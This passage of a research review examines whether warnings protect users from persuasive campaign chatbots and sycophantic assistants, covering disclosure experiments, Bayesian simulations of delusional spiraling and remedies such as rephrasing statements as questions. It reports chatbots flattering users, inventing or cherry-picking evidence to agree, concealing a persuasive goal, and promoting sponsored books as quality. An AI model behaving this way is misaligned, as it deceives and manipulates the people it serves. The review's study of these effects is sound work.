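Every participant saw one warning before one conversation. A voter who sees the same warning before every chat may soon stop reading it, as people do with cookie notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken with repetition, and neither paper can show how quickly. Even after one viewing, only 79% of participants correctly remembered the intent disclosure. If the disclosure worked only on those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

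The experiments could also understate how much warnings protect people. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds in Britain and at least three in America before they could continue. Outside an experiment, someone who reads that a campaign's chatbot is instructed to change her mind can close the window without chatting.

An intent disclosure also works only if the campaign is honest. The researchers wrote both the British card and the chatbot's instructions, so the card quoted the real instructions, including the order to conceal the goal. A campaign that would give its chatbot that order might also write a misleading card, and a card that described the chatbot as a neutral guide could leave voters less guarded than no card at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

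Honest campaigns would have a reason to resist such a rule. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them.

The general warning avoids the problem because it contains nothing that only the campaign knows. A school, an election authority or the company that runs the chat platform could show it without the campaign's cooperation. That is why it matters that Orchinik and Rand detected no advantage for the specific warning. A larger experiment could establish whether leaving out the details makes the warning less protective.

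### When the chatbot is right

A warning that makes people resist a chatbot may also make them resist good information. In the British experiment, automated fact-checking rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure mostly reduced the influence of true statements. This may not be a loss, because a chatbot can mislead by presenting only the facts that favour its side. But the experiment can't show whether warned participants ended up better informed, since most of the policies had no correct answer.

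*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested warnings about a chatbot used to correct mistaken beliefs. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed GPT-4.1 to persuade participants of the economists' view without deceiving them. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning also described political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

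Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced that correction by 23% and the stronger one by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34% to 22% with the stronger warning. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, as those in Britain had, but here they were resisting a correction. The stronger warning also slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots (*d* = −0.10).

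In this experiment, both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI systems may have unspecified biases. This doesn't necessarily contradict Orchinik and Rand, whose general warning mentioned manipulation. The notice here was milder, describing AI systems as "helpful tools" whose designers try to keep them balanced. From the partisan warnings, participants also learned that the chatbot was supposedly on the other side, which they couldn't easily have learned from an argument about rent control. The warnings may therefore have worked more by stirring party loyalty than by improving judgement.

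Orchinik and Rand's finding on trust is only partly reassuring, because people can trust AI as much as before and still reject a sound correction from a chatbot they have just read a warning about. Orchinik and Rand didn't test their warning on a chatbot that was correcting errors, and they name this as a question for later research. Researchers could answer it by giving the same warning to people talking to an accurate chatbot and people talking to a misleading one, and seeing whether it reduces the misleading chatbot's influence more.

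## What a perfectly rational user gains from being warned

When a warning label fails, either users reasoned badly about it or it gave them too little information. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) removed the first possibility by simulating a user who makes no reasoning errors. She talked to a sycophantic chatbot, in some simulations knowing that it might be sycophantic and in others not.

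Researchers wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Allan Brooks, for example, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He eventually suspected the chatbot was sycophantic, but the suspicion didn't stop his spiral into delusion.

### One round of the simulated conversation

The conversation is about a claim that is either true or false, such as "vaccines are dangerous". In the simulations the claim is false, and the user starts out 50% sure of it. Each round has four steps:

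1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and picks the reply that most supports the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
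4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

The chatbot is not trying to convince the user of either side. One version can make up evidence when it is being sycophantic. The other, a "factual" chatbot, can only choose which of its two true facts to mention.

A naive user assumes the chatbot is always impartial, while an informed user knows how it chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, a rate called *π*. The informed user starts by treating every value of *π* from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises that estimate as the replies come in. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of *π*, and counted how often the user at any point became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

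### The same reply with and without a warning

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the user multiplies her odds that the claim is true by the probability of the reply if the claim were true, divided by the probability of the reply if the claim were false.

Suppose the user thinks vaccines are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. She says they are dangerous, and the chatbot's reply supports her. The naive user thinks such a reply has a probability of 3/5 if she is right and 2/5 if she is wrong. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds become 3 to 2, and her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%.

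For the informed user, we set *π* to one half to keep the arithmetic simple and allow the chatbot to invent evidence. Half the time, it agrees with her whatever the facts are. The probability of agreement is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5 = 0.8 if she is right and 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.7 if she is wrong. The ratio is only 8/7, so agreement raises her confidence that she is right from 50% to 53%.

If the reply contradicts her, it must be one of the impartial replies that the chatbot gives half the time, because a sycophantic reply never does. The probability of a contradicting reply is 0.2 if she is right and 0.3 if she is wrong. The naive user would calculate the same ratio, 2/3, so both users' confidence falls from 50% to 40%.

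The naive user reaches a belief of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, once she has heard 12 more agreeing replies than disagreeing ones. The informed user needs 35 agreeing replies if she hears no disagreeing ones, and each disagreeing reply cancels about three agreeing ones.

So the right correction is to discount the chatbot's agreement and heed its disagreement. A general warning to distrust the chatbot leaves out the second half, and this omission can harm users. If a mistaken user voices the same wrong opinion to this chatbot 100 times, on average it will agree 70 times and disagree 30 times.

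| How she reads the replies | Effect of agreement on her odds | Effect of disagreement on her odds | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts them all | × 3/2 | × 2/3 | Virtually certain of the false claim |
| Trusts them all less, by the same amount | × 8/7 | × 7/8 | 99.5% sure of the false claim |
| Discounts only the agreement | × 8/7 | × 2/3 | 94% sure that the claim is false |

If she distrusts every reply equally, her beliefs shift more slowly but still in the wrong direction, because she discounts the 30 replies that could have corrected her as well as the 70 that misled her.

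### How often users became sure of something false

When the chatbot was always sycophantic and invented evidence, half of the naive users became 99% sure of the false claim. The replies contained no information about the world, so each user came to believe whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Even at *π* = 0.1, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

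Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped naive users a lot but didn't solve the problem, because it could still leave out facts that contradicted them. Chandra and colleagues plot their results as curves, but some values can be calculated from the settings. At *π* = 0.5, about 30% of naive users should become sure of the false claim if the chatbot invents evidence, and about 6% if it only selects true facts. With an impartial chatbot, the figure is below 1%.

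Informed users did far better than naive users. The vertical axis on the chart of their results stops at 1.5%, as the trade news site PPC Land points out, whereas the axis for naive users runs to 60%. So at *π* = 0.5, knowing about the sycophancy removed at least 95% of the false certainty when the chatbot invented evidence, and at least three-quarters when it selected true facts. The headline finding that informed users remain vulnerable is correct, but the remaining risk is small. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when a billion people use chatbots.

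Surprisingly, the factual chatbot misled informed users more often than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of true facts. A simpler reason, which may explain part of the result, is that the factual chatbot's agreement still contains some information, because it can support a user only if at least one of its two facts does. At *π* = 0.5, an agreeing reply should raise an informed user's confidence from 50% to 58%, compared with 53% when the evidence may be invented. Fifteen agreeing replies in a row from the factual chatbot would take her to 99%. The extra information usually helps her, but an unlucky run of facts can also convince her of a false claim sooner. With the inventing chatbot, she learns so slowly that she would need roughly 170 rounds on average to become 99% sure even of a true claim, and the simulation stops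 at 100.

Disagreement from a factual sycophant is also stronger evidence than disagreement from an impartial source. A factual sycophant can't lie and looks for facts that support the user, so if it contradicts her, it may well have found none. Her belief should then fall from 50% to 37%, compared with 40% if the source were impartial.

### Why knowing the strategy isn't enough

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in a well-known economics example. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation but must report its outcome honestly.

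With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

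The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. Her belief in guilt is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Bayes' rule requires that average, but it doesn't limit how the prosecutor spreads her beliefs around it. She knows from his strategy that half of the incriminated defendants are innocent, but not which half. Similarly, an informed chatbot user can't tell whether a reply that agrees with her is sincere.

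In the example, the judge's knowledge keeps the investigation from making her less accurate, even though the prosecutor gains from it. She reaches the wrong verdict in 30 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Similarly, a rational user who correctly understands how a chatbot selects its replies is never worse off on average for reading them, because she could always ignore them. She will also rarely become very sure of something false. If she starts at even odds, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, however the chatbot chooses its replies. An informed user who has to guess *π* loses that guarantee for any particular chatbot, but keeps it on average across the chatbots she considers possible.

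The comparison is limited because the prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the sycophantic chatbot favors whatever opinion the user holds. The user can therefore detect the bias by watching how often the chatbot agrees with her.

Detection works best against extreme sycophancy. With invented evidence, informed users did worse than with an impartial chatbot when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5, but their risk fell once *π* reached 0.6. An impartial chatbot agrees 60% of the time with a user who is right and 40% of the time with one who is wrong. A chatbot with *π* = 0.9 agrees at least 94% of the time with either, so users soon detect its bias. But a chatbot with *π* = 1/3 agrees 60% of the time with a user who is wrong, so she can't distinguish it from an impartial chatbot confirming that she is right.

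The user could tell an impartial chatbot from a mildly sycophantic one by arguing the opposite view for a while. The impartial chatbot would agree with her only 40% of the time, and the sycophantic one 73%. The simulated user does this by chance at first, while she is still unsure what to say. As she grows confident, she voices the other view less and less, so she stops testing the chatbot when she most needs to.

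### People who tried to discover a rule

Batista and Griffiths model sycophancy a little differently. Their user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot gives her examples drawn from a world in which that hypothesis is true. She takes them for examples from the real world. If *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ what she knew at the start and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, then

average of P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀).

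The left side is her belief after the example, averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get, and the right side is her belief before it. They are equal because the examples come from her own beliefs, so on average she sees what she expected. Across many users, then, the share who favour the right answer doesn't grow. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her own hypothesis and becomes more and more certain of it.

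Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. A typical wrong guess is "numbers that increase by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Every sequence from the confirming, disconfirming and random chatbots obeyed the true rule.

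| How the chatbot chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's hypothesis (such as 8-10-12) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the hypothesis (such as 2-8-14) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who got random sequences discovered the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. More of them dropped out, but even if every dropout had failed, about 25% of the group would have succeeded. The other differences in discovery are less certain. For instance, the gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but their equivalence bounds for discovery were nearly 12 percentage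 points either way, so a chatbot whose users succeeded almost three times as often as the ordinary one's could have counted as equivalent.

A fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically but no guidance about sequences. Its users discovered the rule 11.8% of the time, so the added praise did no visible harm. Discovery seems to have depended on which examples people saw.

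None of the participants received a warning. In the researchers' model, a perfectly warned user would know that the examples came from her own hypothesis, so she should learn nothing from them and keep the confidence she had. The warning would prevent false certainty but would not bring her closer to the rule. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues had a similar result when *π* was high. Informed users concluded that the chatbot was unreliable, and their confidence stayed close to 50%.

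### Where real users differ from the simulated one

The simulated warning worked far better than the sycophancy labels tested on people in live conversations. One likely reason is that the simulated user expects more sycophancy. The informed user's starting estimate of it averages 50%, while a real user who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with her too readily might assume something like 5%. An agreeing reply should then raise her confidence from 50% to 59%, almost as much as if she had never seen the label.

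Nobody can give the user an exact figure for the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, *π*. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate 50% to 70% for leading models, based on the SycEval benchmark. But Batista and Griffiths note that models in that benchmark abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports that models diagnosing simulated patients switched to the patient's mistaken belief 23.2% of the time overall. When the patient insisted on a made-up illness, Gemma-3-27B adopted it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. These tests measure how often a model gives way, which isn't quite the same as *π*. If the true rate is nearer 20%, naive users are in less danger than the simulations at 50% imply, but informed users would also find the sycophancy hard to detect.

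The informed user also never forgets that the chatbot may have left something out. Real people often forget this, even when they know exactly how a source selects its evidence. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports this result from a laboratory experiment in Bonn. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each between 50 and 150. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw every other number on the side they had guessed, plus enough from the other side to make at least three. They had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before starting.

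In one task, a participant saw 150 and guessed high, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so she should have counted each as about 70 and answered 110. The typical answer was 120, halfway between the correct answer and the 130 she would get by averaging only the visible numbers. People who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number typically answered 110. Feedback on earlier tasks didn't reduce the error, but a short reminder to think about the hidden numbers roughly halved it. This is close to an experiment on informed users of a factual sycophant, and it suggests that many real users would behave like naive ones because the missing evidence doesn't come to mind.

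Real users may also count the same evidence more than once. Each simulated reply uses newly drawn facts, but a real chatbot's tenth reply may only restate its first. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people treat repeated information as if it were new. Such a user could count 35 agreeing replies as separate evidence even if they all came from a single fact.

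Some people may even correct for bias in the wrong direction. According to PsyPost, participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues who saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased tended to see disagreeable ones as highly biased. If a user who shares this perception reads a warning about bias, she could dismiss the replies that contradict her, which are the ones she should trust most.

Other findings suggest that people are harder to mislead than the simulated user. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Participants hardly changed their judgments when the AI confirmed what they already strongly believed, but changed them much more when it contradicted them. This was true whether or not they had read how accurate the AI was. People who respond to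 a chatbot this way already give little weight to agreement and more to disagreement, without being warned. However, these participants had nothing personal at stake, and the AI gave no arguments.

The result also casts doubt on Chandra and colleagues' view that their ideal user is an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. Nobody can draw better conclusions from the replies than an informed user who reasons perfectly, but other people can be better at avoiding false certainty. Someone who ignores the chatbot's agreement will never spiral, whereas the naive user does because she reasons flawlessly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

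Real replies also contain more than one fact. The simulated chatbot gives only one per reply, so a reply that supports the user contains nothing from the other side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the sycophantic chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it did give some against. That may be why it still moved people away from their initial leanings. On questions with a correct answer, participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Even a version instructed to be much more sycophantic didn't detectably push choices further towards people's leanings than no chat.

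## Why some warnings worked and others failed, and which designs that favours

The simulated user who knew her chatbot was sycophantic avoided nearly all of the harm, but real people who read warnings mostly didn't. Some warnings about political chatbots worked fairly well, however. A psychological model of how people correct their own biases helps explain the difference.

### What a person needs to correct a bias

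Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant and then wonders whether his race affected her judgement. She can't find out by examining the judgement, because it would feel the same either way. Wilson and Brekke (1994) called unwanted influences like this mental contamination. Their flow chart, which Stafford (2016) redraws in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*, gives four conditions for undoing one. The person must:

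1. notice the influence;
2. want to correct it;
3. know its direction and size;
4. be able to adjust her judgement.

A warning can help with the first condition and sometimes with the third. It can't easily make users want to correct a judgement they like, and it rarely contains the facts they would need to reach a better one.

Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments that warned people about a possible bias. In a passage quoted by the website Econlib, they describe the results as seemingly contradictory. In some studies awareness removed the bias completely, but in others people corrected too little. Sah and colleagues point out that some people instead discount advice too heavily when the adviser has a conflict of interest, and that the amount of discounting varies widely.

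The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. Cain reports that information can have a lasting effect on people who have been told it is completely useless, because they can't ignore it even though they know they should.

### Ten warnings compared

| What the warning disclosed | New to the user? | Did the user want to resist? | Effect on perception | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
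| Coin jar: the advisor earns more from high guesses | Yes | Yes, accuracy paid | – | Errors grew by 30%, partly because the advice got worse |
| Dice: the advisor gains if she takes the worse die | Yes | Yes, but many felt pressed to help | Trust fell | Compliance with bad advice rose from 52.5% to 81% |
| Imagined doctor: he earns more if she agrees | Yes | Probably | Trust fell | Compliance fell (*d* = −0.52) |
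| Campaign chatbot: it is an AI | No | Some did | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
| Campaign chatbot: it has instructions to change her opinion | Yes | Some did | Seemed colder and more manipulative | Persuasion fell by about half |
| Political chatbot: AI can persuade and be one-sided | Partly | Mostly, as it usually opposed her view | No clear change in trust in AI | Persuasion fell by a quarter to a half |
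| Economics chatbot: it leans towards the other party | Yes | Yes | Trust in chatbots fell slightly | Correction of errors fell by 23% to 28% |
| Relationship chatbot: it may agree when she is wrong | Partly | Probably not, as it took her side | Trust fell slightly | No clear change |
| Writing assistant: it is biased | Yes | Some did | – | No detectable change |
| Bookshop chatbot: it promotes some books | Yes | Probably not much | More people noticed bias | Sponsored choices fell from 61% to 56%, not significant |

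*A dash means that no comparable result is available.*

The third column is a judgement based on each experiment's design, because none of these experiments measured how much participants wanted to resist.

The successful and failed warnings also differ less than the last column suggests. The intent disclosure removed between about 35% and 73% of the campaign chatbot's influence, going by its confidence interval. The bookshop warning might have removed as much as 37%, and the sycophancy labels might have removed as much as 30% of the chatbot's effect on how strongly users felt they were in the right. The general political warning removed only about a quarter if the result is calculated in points. The intent disclosure probably worked better than the bookshop warning, but the general political warning may not have.

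### Testing the explanations

The identity label failed because nearly everyone already knew that the campaign chatbot was an AI. But a warning can give people new information and still have little effect. Without the warning, the bookshop's customers could not have known which books were sponsored, yet more than half of them still chose a sponsored book.

Stating the chatbot's intent isn't enough either. In the bookshop study, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and the labels showed which ones. But the warning was vaguer than the British campaign card, which quoted the chatbot's instructions. It also didn't mention that the chatbot would undersell the other books, so a fuller account of its tactics might have helped more.

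A warning doesn't have to name the direction of the bias to work. The general political warning reduced persuasion without naming it, while the sycophancy labels named it and had no clear effect on influence. People may still need to know the direction, but a political chatbot's arguments usually make it clear.

The best explanation for the overall pattern is that warnings work better when users are motivated to resist. Warnings reduced the chatbot's influence most clearly when it argued against the user or seemed to be on the other political side. They had less effect when it agreed with the user or offered something pleasant. Users of sycophantic chatbots have little reason to resist, since they rate the answers more highly and want to use the chatbot again. Older research on persuasion supports this explanation, because warnings had large effects on topics with immediate consequences for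 the listener and almost none on other topics.

But no experiment with chatbots has isolated the effect of motivation, and the British results provide some evidence that motivation isn't the main factor. If it were, the intent disclosure should have made opponents of a policy argue back much more than supporters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr looked for this difference and didn't find it. They had designed the experiment to detect a moderately large difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

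People's ability to correct for the bias also explains much of the same pattern. A voter who hears a case for the death penalty can usually think of arguments against it. A woman asking about a quarrel doesn't have her sister's account, and a book buyer doesn't have fair descriptions of the other four books. Voters could also protect themselves by keeping the opinion they already had, because the researchers measured how far they moved from it. The book buyer had no earlier choice to return to, and the woman's earlier opinion of the quarrel was the one the chatbot supported.

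Advisees in the coin-jar experiment earned money for accuracy and still corrected badly, so motivation isn't sufficient. Neither explanation fits the writing-assistant experiment well. Many participants probably disagreed with the assistant's suggestions and knew arguments against them, but the warning had no detectable effect. Perhaps they couldn't separate the assistant's arguments from their own, or the experiment was too small.

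Researchers could separate motivation from the other explanations by giving everyone the same warning and randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for or against each person's view. Orchinik and Rand randomised the direction for participants whose first rating was between 40 and 60, but those people had the weakest views, so they would show the smallest difference.

### Stating what the system is trying to do

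The British card has the strongest result of any chatbot warning so far. It stated the chatbot's goal and instructions and listed its means of persuasion as "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these parts together, so it isn't clear which ones a campaign could leave out. The American results suggest that a shorter, less specific notice might also work, but nobody has compared the two directly.

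This evidence supports intent disclosures for chatbots that campaigns use to change political opinions. A reasonable inference is that disclosures would have a similar benefit for chatbots run by charities or lobbyists. The bookshop result suggests they would help less with a seller's chatbot.

An ordinary assistant has no instruction to flatter users, so a notice cannot quote one. The closest honest equivalent is to explain how its training came to favour agreement. This would help users understand why the chatbot agrees with them, but no experiment has tested whether it makes them less convinced.

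### Who should deliver the warning

In the die-roll experiments, disclosure by an outside party removed the backfire but probably offered little protection beyond that.

A disclosure may also seem less like a sign of honesty when it comes from an outside source. *Disclosures About Disclosures* reports an experiment in which people read an agent's email and said which of two policies they would be more likely to buy. They discounted the agent's advice if he disclosed his conflict of interest, and discounted it further if he added that the law required the disclosure. Mentioning the law made him seem less trustworthy, presumably because he no longer got credit for being frank. But in the experiment with imagined doctors, mentioning the law made no visible difference to trust or compliance, so the benefit isn't certain.

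For chatbots, the safest inference is that the model shouldn't deliver the warning. The bookshop models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality, which a fixed notice outside the conversation can't do. A notice that names a regulator or an independent tester as its source might work even better, but this is untested.

### A notice at the moment of decision

In the die-roll experiments, many advisees changed their minds when they could choose again in private. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that patients shouldn't have to make some decisions, such as whether to join a clinical trial, until they have had time to think at home. Similarly, when a user asks a chatbot for help writing to her sister, the app might show a notice and suggest that she wait until the next day to send the message.

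Nobody has tested this in a chat, and it may not work as well there. The die-roll advisees changed their minds once they were away from the pressure of the advisor's presence, but a user who agrees with a chatbot isn't under that pressure to begin with. The conversation may also have changed her view by the time she is ready to write. People who were told just after they finished writing that the writing assistant was biased were still influenced by it. A late notice therefore probably needs to give the user something new to consider, as well as a reason to distrust what she has read.

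### A second opinion alongside the first

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* includes a fourth study that tested such a remedy. Cain and colleagues found that people discounted a single piece of biased advice very little, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they could compare it with unbiased advice. However, a closer analysis showed that this worked only under four conditions:

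- the unbiased advice came with a disclosure that it was unbiased;
- the biased advice came with a disclosure of the conflict;
- the biased advice was clearly biased;
- people received both pieces of advice at the same time.

A bookshop could meet these conditions fairly easily by showing the sponsored chatbot's descriptions beside the publishers' original ones. The conditions are harder to meet for relationship advice. An app can show two answers at once, but sycophancy is often subtle, and somebody has to establish that the second answer is unbiased. Asking a different chatbot isn't enough, because the eleven models Cheng and colleagues tested sided on average with about half of the people whom others had blamed, and a second chatbot would also have only the user's version of events.

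Showing users the same chatbot siding with both sisters might work better because it would make the bias obvious. This is an inference from the human study and still needs testing.

Second opinions can also affect the first advisor. In the four experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, advisors gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor, and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get. A chatbot can't react this way if it has no information about the second opinion. But its developer knows about it, and might feel less obliged to fix the first answer if users can press a button for another one, so a weak second opinion could be worse than none.

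### Training users

Lessons in AI literacy take longer than reading a warning, but they have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study to support their suggestion that a false sense of understanding can make users rely on AI more, but a failure to reduce reliance does not show that reliance increased. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

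Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested training aimed at sycophancy itself. The 60 participants had little experience of chatbots, and their average age was 50. Each person ranked items for a hypothetical survival situation in four tasks, two before the training and two after. In each task, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a revised one. The researchers compared the rankings with an expert's.

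Participants' mistakes carried over into the chatbot's advice. For each extra wrong item in a participant's first ranking, the advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average. The more of a participant's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse their final ranking was.

Everyone then watched a short video that explained sycophancy, among other things. One group then learned five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other learned five techniques against sycophancy, such as leaving personal assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The training against sycophancy did not detectably reduce the number of errors the chatbot repeated or improve the final rankings. It did cut the odds of the chatbot putting a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had by about three quarters.

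Part of that one success may have been a return to normal, because on a related measure the chatbot had at first copied the specially trained group's order more closely than the other group's. Both groups had learned about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether learning about it helps. With only 60 people, it may also have been too small to detect a useful improvement in the rankings. Koyuturk and colleagues add that some of the copying may come from language models' tendency to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, rather than from sycophancy. Users can't prevent that reuse by being more suspicious.

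### Scores aimed at developers

A published sycophancy score wouldn't depend on users noticing, wanting or knowing anything, because its purpose is to make developers improve their models. The experiments with dots and the studies of doctors support such disclosure, but only for human advisors who could avoid a conflict of interest. Extending their findings to chatbot developers is an inference, and it also requires a score worth publishing.

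Current scores depend heavily on how testers obtain them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a test in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answer 46% of the time. The paper also notes that most benchmarks use another AI model as the judge, and researchers often haven't checked whether the judge's ratings match people's.

A chatbot's sycophancy score can depend almost as much on the grader as on the chatbot. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, had two AI models grade the same answers for sycophancy. On the scale of their statistical model, switching graders changed the result by 1.44. GPT-4o and GPT-5, the most and least sycophantic of the three chatbots tested, differed by 1.56, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by only 0.42. A public ranking would therefore need a fixed set of prompts, a grader that has been checked against human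 judgments, and a tester independent of the chatbot companies.

### Changing the answers instead

Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also found a way to reduce sycophancy without involving the user. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), each in positive and negative forms. They also wrote the beliefs and convictions in the third person ("The user believes that..."). This gave 440 prompts, and each chatbot answered every prompt ten times.

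The chatbots showed almost no sycophancy when they answered questions, but considerably more when they responded to the same ideas phrased as statements. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary, puts the gap at 24 percentage points. That figure is hard to interpret because most scores were low, with a median of 1 on a scale from 0 to 15. Sycophancy rose sharply when a prompt expressed the idea as a belief instead of a plain statement, and slightly further when it expressed the idea as a conviction.

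The researchers then tested ways to treat statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| What the chatbot did with a statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1.13 |
| Answered under an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that a separate model had made from it | −0.55 |

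Turning the statement into a question reduced sycophancy about one and a half times as much as the plain instruction did, and using a separate model reduced it nearly three times as much. The separate model probably helped more because the answering model never received the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction.

This remedy requires less effort from users than a label does, because a developer can build it into the system. It works even for someone who enjoys agreement and ignores every warning. But Dubois and colleagues measured the chatbots' answers, not their effect on people. Nobody has shown that users who receive the rephrased version become less sure that they were right.

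Rephrasing a user's statement as a question may also help less with a real quarrel than with a one-line opinion. Suppose a woman writes three paragraphs about her sister and ends with "I was right not to lend her the money". A second model can turn the last line into "Was it right not to lend her the money?", but the three paragraphs will still favour the woman's side. Dubois and colleagues tested only single AI-written messages, on questions with no correct answer. They also warn that automatic rephrasing could change what a user meant or remove reassurance the user needed. A question can still reveal which answer the user wants, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines such questions across 106 models.

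Users can try a simple version by asking "Was I right?" instead of saying that they were. That advice is easier to follow than a warning to be sceptical because it specifies what to type.

Retraining the model is harder. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested training a model on prompts that openly ask for sycophancy, in the hope that it will stop being sycophantic when nobody asks. On a set of arithmetic problems, this rarely led the model to correct the user's false claim. A model can stop agreeing without learning to give the right answer. Still, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, so developers can evidently make progress.

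A chatbot can behave better without constantly disagreeing with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could present several perspectives or, before offering any validation, ask questions that help users think. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, similarly recommend "calibrated friction" for chatbots that help people with personal decisions.

The experiments suggest that changing a chatbot's answers could do much more than labelling them. Replacing the sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one shifted people's sense of being in the right by *d* = 0.63, compared with less than 0.1 for a label. A chatbot should be balanced rather than disapproving, and a balanced one would produce a smaller shift, but even a third of that effect would be more than twice the effect of the labels.

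### Whether chatbots should carry labels anyway

The best argument for labels is that people deserve accurate information when they make decisions, whatever effect the labels have. Loewenstein and colleagues still think this after years of documenting how disclosure fails. A user who would object to a flattering chatbot can't do so if she doesn't know that it flatters her. A banner is also cheap, and companies can add one long before they know how to fix a model.

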